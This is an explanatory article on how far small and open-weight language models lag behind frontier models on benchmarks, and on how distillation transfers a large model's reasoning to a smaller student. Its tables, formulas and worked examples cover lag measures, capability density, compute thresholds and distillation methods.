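| Epoch AI, an older estimate | Open-weight models of any size | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models of any size | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Best open-weight model of any size (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Best American open-weight model of any size (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |

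Only the gaming-card estimate has much to do with small models, and even there the highest scores came from models with 14 to 33 billion parameters. The Ergo model has 1.1 trillion. The often-quoted three or four months is therefore the gap between open and closed labs, and a model that fits on a phone is further behind.

Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months.

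### Small models on one exam

In early 2023, Meta's LLaMA 7B solved 11% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, a 3.8B model, solved 82.5% in April 2024, thirteen months after OpenAI reported 92% for GPT-4. Not every new small model improved this much. The base models of Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, released within a week of each other in September 2024, are 54 points apart on GSM8K.

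GPQA Diamond gives a longer record than the easier GSM8K, and Epoch AI collected dated GPQA scores for both small and frontier models. The table matches each small model with the first frontier model that equalled or beat its score. The scores are Epoch's except for Qwen3 4B, which Zhu and colleagues tested, and Gemma, whose score Google DeepMind reported.

| Small model | Released | Score | First frontier model to reach it | Lag |
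|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 18.0% | None needed (guessing scores 25%) | – |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 30.0% | GPT-4, June 2023 version (31%) | 10 months |
| EXAONE Deep 7.8B | March 2025 | 62.6% | o1-preview, September 2024 (73%) | 6 months |
| Qwen3 4B | April 2025 | 54.5% | o1-mini, September 2024 (60%) | 7½ months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 61.0% | o1-mini at high effort, September 2024 (62%) | 8½ months |
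| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 61.1% | o1-mini at high effort, September 2024 (62%) | 11 months |
| Gemma 4 E2B | April 2026 | 43.4% | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (47%) | 25 months |

Mistral 7B and LG's EXAONE Deep are about the same size and were released 17 months apart. In that time, the best score for a model this size rose from worse than guessing to well above any frontier model's score before September 2024.

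All four matches for 2025 fall on the same day, September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to write long reasoning traces. The best score in Epoch AI's data until then was 54%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Because the best score jumped that day, a tiny difference in a small model's score can change its lag by months. Qwen3 4B scored 54.5% and is 7½ months behind. With one fewer correct answer out of 198, it would have equalled Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its lag would have been ten months.

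The lag grew during 2025. The small models in Epoch AI's list stayed at 60% to 63% from March to August, while the frontier rose from 79% to 87%. Small models did become more efficient, as Hunyuan 4B, from the Chinese company Tencent, scored nearly the same as EXAONE Deep with about half as many parameters.

Gemma 4 E2B is the newest of these models but looks much worse than the others. It is a general-purpose model for phones, whereas EXAONE Deep and the DeepSeek model specialize in reasoning. Gemma's 25-month lag is still as real as Hunyuan's 11-month lag.

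A model's lag behind the frontier can differ greatly from one test to another. Hunyuan 4B scored about the same as o1-mini on GPQA Diamond, but only 52% to o1-mini's 74% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. Claude 3 Opus had already scored 70% on MMLU-Pro in February 2024, so Hunyuan was at least 17 months behind on that test. DeepSeek's 8B model matched o1-mini on both exams. A lag on one exam is weak evidence of a model's general ability unless the lag is similar on a second exam.

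### Models that fit on one graphics card

Models of about 30B follow the frontier more closely. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5 at medium effort, and that Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at low effort. The effort setting controls how long GPT-5 reasons before it answers. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so Gemma was eight months behind, in the middle of Epoch AI's range.

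"GPT-5 level" is a generous description, since neither model matched GPT-5 at high effort. In factual recall, both were far behind GPT-5 even at low and medium effort, and the frontier score had meanwhile risen to 57. But both were a large improvement over earlier models of this size, such as Gemma 3 from March 2025, which scored 10 on the same version of the index.

Most of that gain remains when reasoning is switched off. Gemma 4 31B scored 32 without reasoning, which accounts for 22 of the 29 points. Turning reasoning on added the other 7 and more than quintupled the number of tokens the model wrote over the whole index, from 7.1 million to 39 million. Qwen3.5 27B gained 5 points from reasoning while writing four times as many tokens. But training on reasoning may also have improved the answers given with reasoning off, so these figures don't separate the effect of that training from other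 changes between generations.

Artificial Analysis also gives scores for Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3 235B A22B: 20 for the original version and 30 for the July 2025 update. The dense 27B model, with about a ninth of the parameters, overtook it within a year. The 27B model needs less memory but does slightly more arithmetic per token, because the older model has only 22B active parameters.

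### The gap on a common scale

The Progress Index gives the best comparison for the newest small models because it puts models of all sizes on one scale. The table combines the lists for models with up to 4B parameters and with 4B to 40B parameters with Raschka's figures for the leaders in December 2026.

| Group | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4B | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 242 |
| Up to 10B | K2 Horizon 7B | 263 |
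| About 30B | Nanbeige4.3-33B | 306 |
| Open-weight, any size | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 |
| All publicly available models | Claude Fable 5.2 | 368 |

The two K2 Horizon models come from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi. The smaller one is 95 points behind the best open-weight model, which is 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, so its total gap to the frontier is 126 points. About three quarters of that gap therefore has to do with size, or with things that usually go with size, such as a larger training budget. Being open-weight accounts for at most the remaining quarter.

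An indirect comparison suggests that K2 Horizon 3.7B is at least 16 months behind the frontier as of December 2026. It scores 242 on the Progress Index, while Gemma 4 31B scores 254. On the Intelligence Index, Gemma 4 31B equalled GPT-5 at low effort. If the two indexes rank these models alike, GPT-5 would score about 254 on the Progress Index at low effort and more at higher settings, so the frontier had passed 242 by the time GPT-5 was released in August 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only three months behind, although both it and K2 Horizon 3.7B are among the best open-weight models of their size.

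On this scale, too, a model's score depends heavily on its reasoning effort. Qwen3.8 27B scores 303 at its highest effort, 283 at low effort and 262 without reasoning. K2 Horizon 7B scores 263, so it does about as well as Qwen3.8 27B without reasoning, a model almost four times its size.

Going by the following scores, models of around 2B have roughly kept pace with the frontier but not gained on it. Qwen3.5 2B, from early 2026, scores 177 and MiniCPM5-2B, from September, scores 221, a gain of 44 points in a little over half a year. The frontier reached 323 with Claude Fable 5 in June and stood at 368 in early December, a gain of at most 45 points in just under six months.

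Other figures make progress look slower. More than a year after its release in July 2025, Qwen3 4B 2507 still ranks fourth among models of up to 4B parameters on Artificial Analysis. Two of the three models that have overtaken it have under 3B parameters, so developers seem to have put much of their effort into fitting the same ability into less memory.

### How small models do on harder tests

Small models score very low on the current, harder version of the Intelligence Index, which Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched it. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scores 11, the highest of any open-weight model with under 4B active parameters. K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B, which has 2.4 times as many total parameters, scores 14, and Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30B model, scores 6.

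How close a model appears to the frontier can depend heavily on the benchmark version. In August 2026, Willison (2026) reported that Qwen3.8 27B scored 52, one point behind open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, while the leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 63. On the current version, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20. In three months, it went from about five sixths of the leading score to about a third, although its weights had not changed.

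Willison also noted that Qwen3.8 27B had the same score as GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum effort. OpenAI had released Luna just over a month earlier, in July, but that gap understates the lag behind the frontier because Luna was the weakest of three GPT-5.6 models. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave the strongest, Sol, a score of 59, and two labs already had models above 50 in early June.

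The scores are low partly because the new index gives most of its weight to long tasks, where small error rates compound. If a task has 100 steps and every one must be right, a model that gets 99% of steps right succeeds 37% of the time, and one that gets 95% right succeeds 0.6%. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, so this calculation overstates the effect, but the stronger model is probably better at fixing them too.

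The other reason is that 60% of the new index uses private test sets or secret answers, so developers can hardly tune a model to those parts. The switch to the new version also hurt large open models. Artificial Analysis reports that it widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from 3 points to 12. The total scores don't show how much of this came from longer tasks and how much from secrecy.

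### Why a short lag can go with a large gap

A lag measures time and a gap measures ability. The speed of the frontier connects them:

gap ≈ the frontier's rate of improvement × lag

On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier. That lag amounted to 31 points on the Progress Index because the frontier had gained about 10 points a month since September. At 3 points a month, the same lag would have meant a gap of only 9 points. When the frontier speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in days stays the same.

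Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models began to rise. A model four months behind the frontier now trails by nearly twice as many points as it would have in 2023.

The pace may have increased again since then. The highest score that Epoch AI published in May 2026 was about 159, for GPT-5.5 Pro. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's figures, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores whenever it adds models and tests, which can shift older ones by a few points, so the rise of 15 points in seven months is approximate. It is still large compared with the 52 points the frontier gained in the three years and eight months since GPT-4.

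The four-month lag that Epoch AI found in early 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete, as measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. If this still holds, closed frontier models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could. Small models were further behind.

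Whether the lag in time or the gap in ability matters more depends on the use. Someone who wants a phone to explain a physics problem needs a fixed level of ability, and the lag is roughly how long they must wait after the first frontier model reaches that level before they can have it offline. Once a small model has reached that level, further progress at the frontier doesn't make it less useful for that purpose. The gap matters more to a company defending its software against attackers who use the newest models, and when the frontier is advancing quickly, even a three-month lag can put the company at a serious disadvantage.

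### The densing law

All of these comparisons hold the size of the small model roughly constant and look at its score. It is also possible to fix the score and ask how many parameters it takes. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Densing Law of LLMs*, where they define the capability density of a model as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Density is that count divided by the model's actual parameter count, so a 3B model that does as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 4.

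To find this number, the team trained a series of reference models, each with under a billion parameters, on the same kind of data. They fitted a scaling law like the Chinchilla formula to the results, along with an S-shaped curve that predicts benchmark scores from loss. They then used the curves in reverse to convert a score into a loss, and that loss into the size of the reference model that would reach it when trained on a fixed amount of text.

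Xiao, Cai and colleagues applied this to 51 open-weight models, using tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then plotted the highest density so far against the release date, and found that its logarithm rose in nearly a straight line:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

Here t is time, and A and B are constants. The density doubles every ln 2 ÷ A, which came to about 3.5 months. If this continued, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall by a factor of 11 each year.

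Newer models fit this prediction in one case and fall far short of it in another. K2 Horizon 7B scores higher on the Progress Index than Gemma 4 31B, which is more than four times as large and at most eight months older. The law predicts a fivefold reduction in size over eight months. It also predicts a reduction of more than twentyfold in the 16 months after July 2025, so a model with under 0.2B parameters should by now match Qwen3 4B 2507. But the smallest model that Artificial Analysis ranks above Qwen3 4B 2507 is LFM3-1.7B, which has a little over 40% as many parameters.

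The Progress Index covers different abilities from the tests behind the law, so the second case does not refute the law, but it suggests that the trend depends on which tests and models are used. The law also tracks only the densest model at each date, so a typical new model may be far below the trend line.

Part of the rise in density comes from longer training. As a rough estimate, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that a 1.7B model trained on 36 trillion tokens, like Qwen3 1.7B, has the same loss as a 3.3B model trained on 1 trillion. If the reference models were trained on 1 trillion tokens, the small model would have a density of about 2 without any improvement in its design or data. That is only one doubling, while the law implies almost seven in two years. Better data, distillation and tuning to the tests must account for the rest.

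The conversion from scores to parameters is unreliable for high scores. For example, if the reference curve reaches 88% at 100B parameters and 90% at 400B, a model that improves from 88% to 90% quadruples its effective size by answering only two more questions in every hundred correctly. The reference models also all had fewer than a billion parameters, so effective sizes in the tens of billions are extrapolated far beyond the data.

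Benchmark tuning and contamination would also inflate densities, since later models have had more opportunity for both. The same objections came up in the discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an essay on how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls. One critic agreed that the usual estimate of a threefold fall per year was too low, but thought the essay's figure was too high for these reasons. The author accepted both objections as important limitations.

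The critic wanted to discount gains from reasoning training, while the author thought a better training method was progress, just as the transformer had been. The disagreement matters for the densing law because density is based on parameter count, not on how long a model thinks. A 3B model that writes 30,000 tokens to match a 12B model's short answer has a density of 4, but it may need far more computation per answer.

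The law also comes from people with an interest in small models, as several of its authors work at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, which founded OpenBMB. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and independent scores clearly show the same general direction. The doubling time is much less certain, so a forecast that extends it for several years would be unwise.

### Rules that count training compute

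Regulators who use training compute to decide which models need oversight will miss much of the computation that contributes to a small model's ability. Under the EU's AI Act, they presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training a 3B model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 3 billion × 36 trillion, or 6.5 × 10²³, operations, which is about a fifteenth of the threshold. The model would need more than 550 trillion tokens to exceed it. This calculation excludes the computation used to train a "teacher", a larger model whose outputs the small model learns from. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and puts GPT-5, more speculatively, at 6.6 × 10²⁵. A small model that learned from a teacher like GPT-5 would get part of its ability from a training run about 100 times as large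 as its own. The Act's preamble counts computation for generating synthetic data, which would include the teacher's written answers, but it does not mention the computation used to train the teacher.

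## How does a large model pass its reasoning to a small one?

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's next-token probabilities, from text the teacher has written, or from the teacher's token-by-token scores of the student's own text. None of these methods copies the teacher's parameters into the student. They differ in cost and in how much access to the teacher they need.

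### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, a network is trained only on the right answer to each example, but its output also includes probabilities for the wrong answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a BMW, to which a good image classifier assigns a tiny probability of "garbage truck", yet one many times higher than that of "carrot". These ratios between wrong answers reflect how the network generalises, and a student model that reproduces them learns more from each example. In the same way, a student language model can learn from the probabilities its teacher assigns to every token in the vocabulary, rather than only from the one token that comes next in the training text.

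Very small probabilities have almost no influence on training, so Hinton and colleagues raised them by means of a temperature, T. The network computes a score z for each option and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

At a temperature of 1, this is the usual formula, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. A teacher that gives three options 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1 gives them about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. The student trains at the raised temperature and returns to 1 for use. If the data also includes the right answers, the loss combines both targets:

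loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(teacher, student) + w × H(right answer, student)

The cross-entropy H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ is lowest when the student's probabilities q equal the target p. The first term uses the raised temperature T, and the second uses a temperature of 1. The weight w is usually small. The factor T² keeps the teacher's influence on the student from shrinking as the temperature rises.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another run, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the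 small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

Very small students did better at lower temperatures, which give less weight to the least likely options. Hinton and colleagues took this as a sign that a student too small to learn all of the teacher's output may benefit from ignoring part of it.

With language models, this method requires access to the teacher's probabilities and is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. Developers therefore use it mainly within one model family, including to repair models they have pruned.

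### Forward and reverse divergence

The usual measure of how far a student's probabilities q are from a teacher's probabilities p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It has two directions:

forward KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

reverse KL = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

The forward and reverse divergences are both zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens, and the student assigns them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The forward divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.243 − 0.086 − 0.069 = 0.088. The reverse divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.162 + 0.115 + 0.139 = 0.092.

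The two values are close because this student is roughly right about everything. They differ much more when a student is too small to copy all that the teacher does. In the next example, two tokens begin two equally good solutions, and the third is a mistake:

| Model | Solution A | Solution B | Mistake | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
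| Student that commits to A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Student that spreads evenly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL heavily penalises a student for neglecting something the teacher often does, so it favours the student that spreads its probability evenly, even though that student makes the mistake a third of the time. Reverse KL penalises a student for doing what the teacher rarely does, so it favours the one that commits to a single good solution. For a small reasoning model, one reliable method is usually more useful than a vague imitation of several. However, the model's answers will be less varied, which can matter when a user lets it make many attempts.

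### Learning from text the teacher writes

Commercial services usually provide a model's text but not its full probabilities. A student can still learn from the text through ordinary next-token prediction. This approximately minimises the forward divergence, because tokens appear in the text roughly in proportion to the probabilities the teacher assigns them.

Microsoft's Phi models made the approach well known. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the training of Phi-1, a programming model with 1.3B parameters. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write about a billion tokens of Python textbooks and exercises, varying the topics and intended readers to make the books more diverse. They added about 6 billion tokens of web code that a classifier had picked for its educational value. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, up from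 29% before it was trained on the exercises.

A model can learn better from a synthetic textbook than from ordinary web text because the textbook explains things in order and leaves out most of the noise. But it also leaves out the false starts, checks and corrections that a model needs for problems it cannot solve at once.

### The DeepSeek-R1 traces

In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671B parameters, together with six smaller models trained on its reasoning traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only those with the right answer. A script checked the answers where possible, while another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared others with a reference answer. DeepSeek also threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read.

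This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which DeepSeek added 200,000 on subjects such as writing and translation. The 395,000 mathematics samples averaged about 6,100 tokens, and the 211,000 programming samples about 7,400. The students trained on the whole collection two or three times using ordinary next-token prediction, with no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used the same samples in training R1.

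| Student's starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| *For comparison:* R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
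| *For comparison:* GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 1.5B student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but it was 16 points behind on both the science questions in GPQA Diamond and the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. The traces evidently passed on competition mathematics much better than scientific knowledge. On AIME, size made a large difference up to 14B and a small one beyond that. The table probably understates the effect of size on mathematics, because only the two smallest students began as specialised mathematics models.

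The whole collection comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, some four thousand times less than the 18 trillion used in Qwen2.5's original training. The students could hardly have learned most of the mathematics they needed from so little text. More likely, they already knew much of it and learned from the traces how to use it over thousands of tokens, including when to check a step or try something else.

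DeepSeek then tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the same Qwen2.5 32B base model by reinforcement learning alone for over 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. It also trailed by 7 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on LiveCodeBench. This was a single training run, and a better reinforcement-learning recipe might have narrowed the gap. But the comparison made distillation look like the obvious choice for anyone with a small model and access to a strong one.

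### Letting the student write

A student model trained only on good traces is not trained to recover from its own mistakes. During training, it predicts each token from text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text, and one mistake can lead to a situation that none of the traces covered.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the solution. The teacher then reads it and computes how probable it would have found each token. The score for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's:

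score = ln p − ln q

With the probabilities from the earlier example, the student gets a score of ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41 for choosing the first token, −0.29 for the second and −0.69 for the third. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely and those with low scores less likely. Since the student chooses the tokens 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, its average score is −0.092. This average is the negative of the reverse divergence, so raising it brings the student closer to the teacher.

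A 10,000-token trace thus receives 10,000 scores, one for each token choice. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer gives the same trace one reward, so the student needs many attempts to learn which choices earned it. Scoring is also fairly quick for the teacher, because a transformer can process a finished text in parallel but must generate text one token at a time.

Alibaba used both kinds of distillation for its smaller Qwen3 models and called the process strong-to-weak distillation. The students first trained on text from larger Qwen3 models and then wrote their own answers for a larger model to grade. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this second stage with reinforcement learning. Both runs began with the same 8B model, which had already learned from teacher-written text:

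| Training of the 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the GPU hours, not counting those spent training the teacher. It raised pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both scores unchanged. Each increase amounts to one more problem out of 30, so this is weak evidence that distillation adds new abilities while reinforcement learning only makes existing ones more reliable.

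*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) changes the scoring so that a student can go further than its teacher. The ordinary score is equivalent to a reward minus a penalty. The reward measures how much more probable a token is for the teacher than for a reference model, and the penalty keeps the student close to that reference. If the trainer multiplies the reward by more than one, the student moves past the teacher in the direction in which the teacher differs from the reference. In the experiments with small models, a 30B mixture-of-experts model teaches Qwen3 students of 1.7B and 4B. The reference is the student's starting version or, if the trainer has it, the teacher before reinforcement learning.

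### When distillation is worth its cost

Whether distillation saves computation depends on whether a teacher must first be trained. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, extends scaling laws like Chinchilla's to students that learn to match a teacher's probabilities during their main training. In this law, the student's loss depends on its size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size matters only because it affects the teacher's loss.

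By a rough calculation, training a 3B student takes about 18 billion operations per token, and a dense 30B teacher needs another 60 billion to supply its probabilities. A lab could use the compute for distilling on 1 trillion tokens to train the student on about 4.3 trillion tokens without a teacher. If the lab also had to train the teacher, on 600 billion tokens, the total compute would be enough to train the student on more than 10 trillion tokens without distillation. But if a hundred students shared that teacher, training it would add less than 2% to the compute for each student.

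Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training at equal compute if the teacher already exists or will be used for many students, but only up to a certain amount of training, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up. If a lab would have to train a teacher for a single student, it generally does better to use that compute to train the student directly.

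These results concern the prediction of general text, so they do not carry over directly to reasoning traces. Training on traces takes far less computation. For a 1.5B student, two or three passes over DeepSeek's collection take about 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of what its original training took. Most of the computation goes into creating a model that can write good traces, and a developer who downloads published traces can skip that step.

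### Can a teacher be too strong?

In the law from *Distillation Scaling Laws*, the student's loss follows a U-shaped curve, first falling and then rising as the teacher gets better. Researchers call this the capacity gap. An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher's size. In its experiments, which cut teachers of various sizes down into students, the best teacher's size grew roughly in proportion to the student's.

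The question is more disputed for reasoning traces. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that students of up to about 3B parameters often learn better from weaker teachers or shorter traces. They compared a 3B Qwen2.5 teacher with a 72B one, and short traces from a 32B model with long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. For fairness, they kept only the problems that both teachers in a pair had solved.

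*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, April 2026) repeated these experiments and added the students' scores before distillation. On five mathematics tests, most students scored higher before distillation than after learning from either teacher, so the original comparison mostly showed which teacher lowered the scores less.

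DeepSeek succeeded under very different conditions, so the two results may not conflict. DeepSeek mostly trained base models, on 600,000 traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained models that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, on solutions to the 7,500 or so training problems of the MATH benchmark. A small amount of imitation may have disturbed skills those students already had. The paper does not establish the cause, but this explanation fits its finding that students that received fewer parameter updates lost less.

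The same team then chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic puzzles, on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. Each teacher contributed all the problems it had solved. With 14B and 72B teachers, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and 8 of these showed signs of a capacity gap, where the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher. With short and long traces, only 2 of 10 tasks showed signs of a gap.

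Eight out of eleven does little to refute the capacity gap. But most of the results came from single runs on small test sets, and when the team repeated four tasks with three random seeds, no capacity gap appeared consistently. On tasks where one teacher was much stronger than the other, the stronger teacher's students did as well or better. Most of that benefit came from the stronger teacher having solved more problems. The results support choosing the stronger teacher when the difference is large, after checking that distillation improves the student at all.

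For very small students, how the teacher writes may matter as much as how strong it is. *BRIDGE* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3B student that, after copying long traces, repeated the question twelve times and then gave a wrong answer. Yet when the same kind of student could read the teacher's solutions to 568 problems it had failed, it wrote correct, shorter versions of 550 of them. Yu and colleagues built a training course on this ability, in which the student puts shuffled steps back in order and fills in missing ones, then earns rewards for short, correct answers. Their Qwen2.5 3B model became 11.29% more accurate on GSM8K than the original and used 27.4% fewer tokens.

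Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, adapt the teacher instead. Before distillation, they use reinforcement learning to reward the teacher for answers that are correct, no longer than necessary, and probable under the student model, especially at the tokens where the two models disagree most. The simpler method of training the teacher directly to match the student lowered the teacher's accuracy on questions about dates from 59.2% to 43.8%, as it picked up the student's mistakes.

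With ordinary distillation from a 3B teacher, a 0.5B student averaged 39.2% on four sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. The reward-based version raised that to 45.5% with the same teacher. For a 270M student with a 1B teacher, the average rose from 24.1% to 27.1%. On the harder MATH benchmark, the 0.5B student gained only 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the distillation method. These teachers are too small for the experiment to show much about whether a frontier model is too strong to teach a 3B one, but it does show that a teacher can become more useful without becoming much more capable.

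A large model can also help a smaller one without any training. In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 solve problems and write general notes on its methods for weaker models to consult. The notes raised Qwen3.5 27B's average score on four kinds of task from 0.730 to 0.800, mostly because of gains on one task, matching columns between tables. The size of the gap between the models did not predict the benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about equally far behind Opus on spatial puzzles and word groups, but the notes closed half the gap on spatial puzzles and none of it on word groups. They also had no effect on its performance in competition mathematics. Notes helped when they applied to many problems and contained a step that the weaker model had been leaving out.

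### What commercial models give away

Anyone who can use a commercial model can collect its answers and train a student on them. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured how much a 3B Llama model gains from this. They trained it on problems from GSM8K and MATH, with either the bare answers or reasoning from one of three commercial models:

| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
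|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and bare answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On GSM8K, nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning in the training examples. A student trained only on answers learns to skip the written steps. On MATH, training on reasoning added at most 5 points over training on answers alone, so a few thousand examples were far from enough to teach a 3B model competition mathematics.

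The form of the reasoning also matters. Allouah and colleagues report that students trained on summaries learn less than those trained on full traces but still gain a good deal of ability, while those trained on bare answers generally learn the least. Traces from commercial models are not necessarily better for training. Full traces from an open-weight 7B model, itself one of the DeepSeek students, brought the same 3B student to about 57% on GSM8K, slightly higher than traces from any of the three commercial models did.

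Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now limit what users see of their models' reasoning, for example by hiding the full trace or showing a summary. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid doing this to build competing products. DeepSeek later said, during the peer review of its R1 paper, that it had not trained R1 on reasoning traces from OpenAI's models, though the base model's training data included web pages that may contain AI-written text.

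Technical defences have had limited success so far. Antidistillation sampling alters the teacher's choice of tokens to make its traces less useful for training. On GSM8K, it cut the student's accuracy from 57% to 34% and lowered the teacher's by about 5 points. But when Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the traces that helped it most, its accuracy recovered to 52%. Another team's defence rewrites traces and reportedly cut a student's accuracy from 58% to 9%. But in the published data, it shortened the median trace from 240 words to two, which would also make the traces of little use to paying customers.

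### Could a small model have found the skill itself?

Distillation proves that a small network can hold a skill, but not that anyone could have produced the skill without a large network. In a problem studied by Wies, Levine and Shashua, for example, a small network can easily represent a rule that it cannot find from final answers alone. If large models must always discover a method first, the success of small models depends partly on large ones, and stopping work on large models would eventually stop progress in small ones too.

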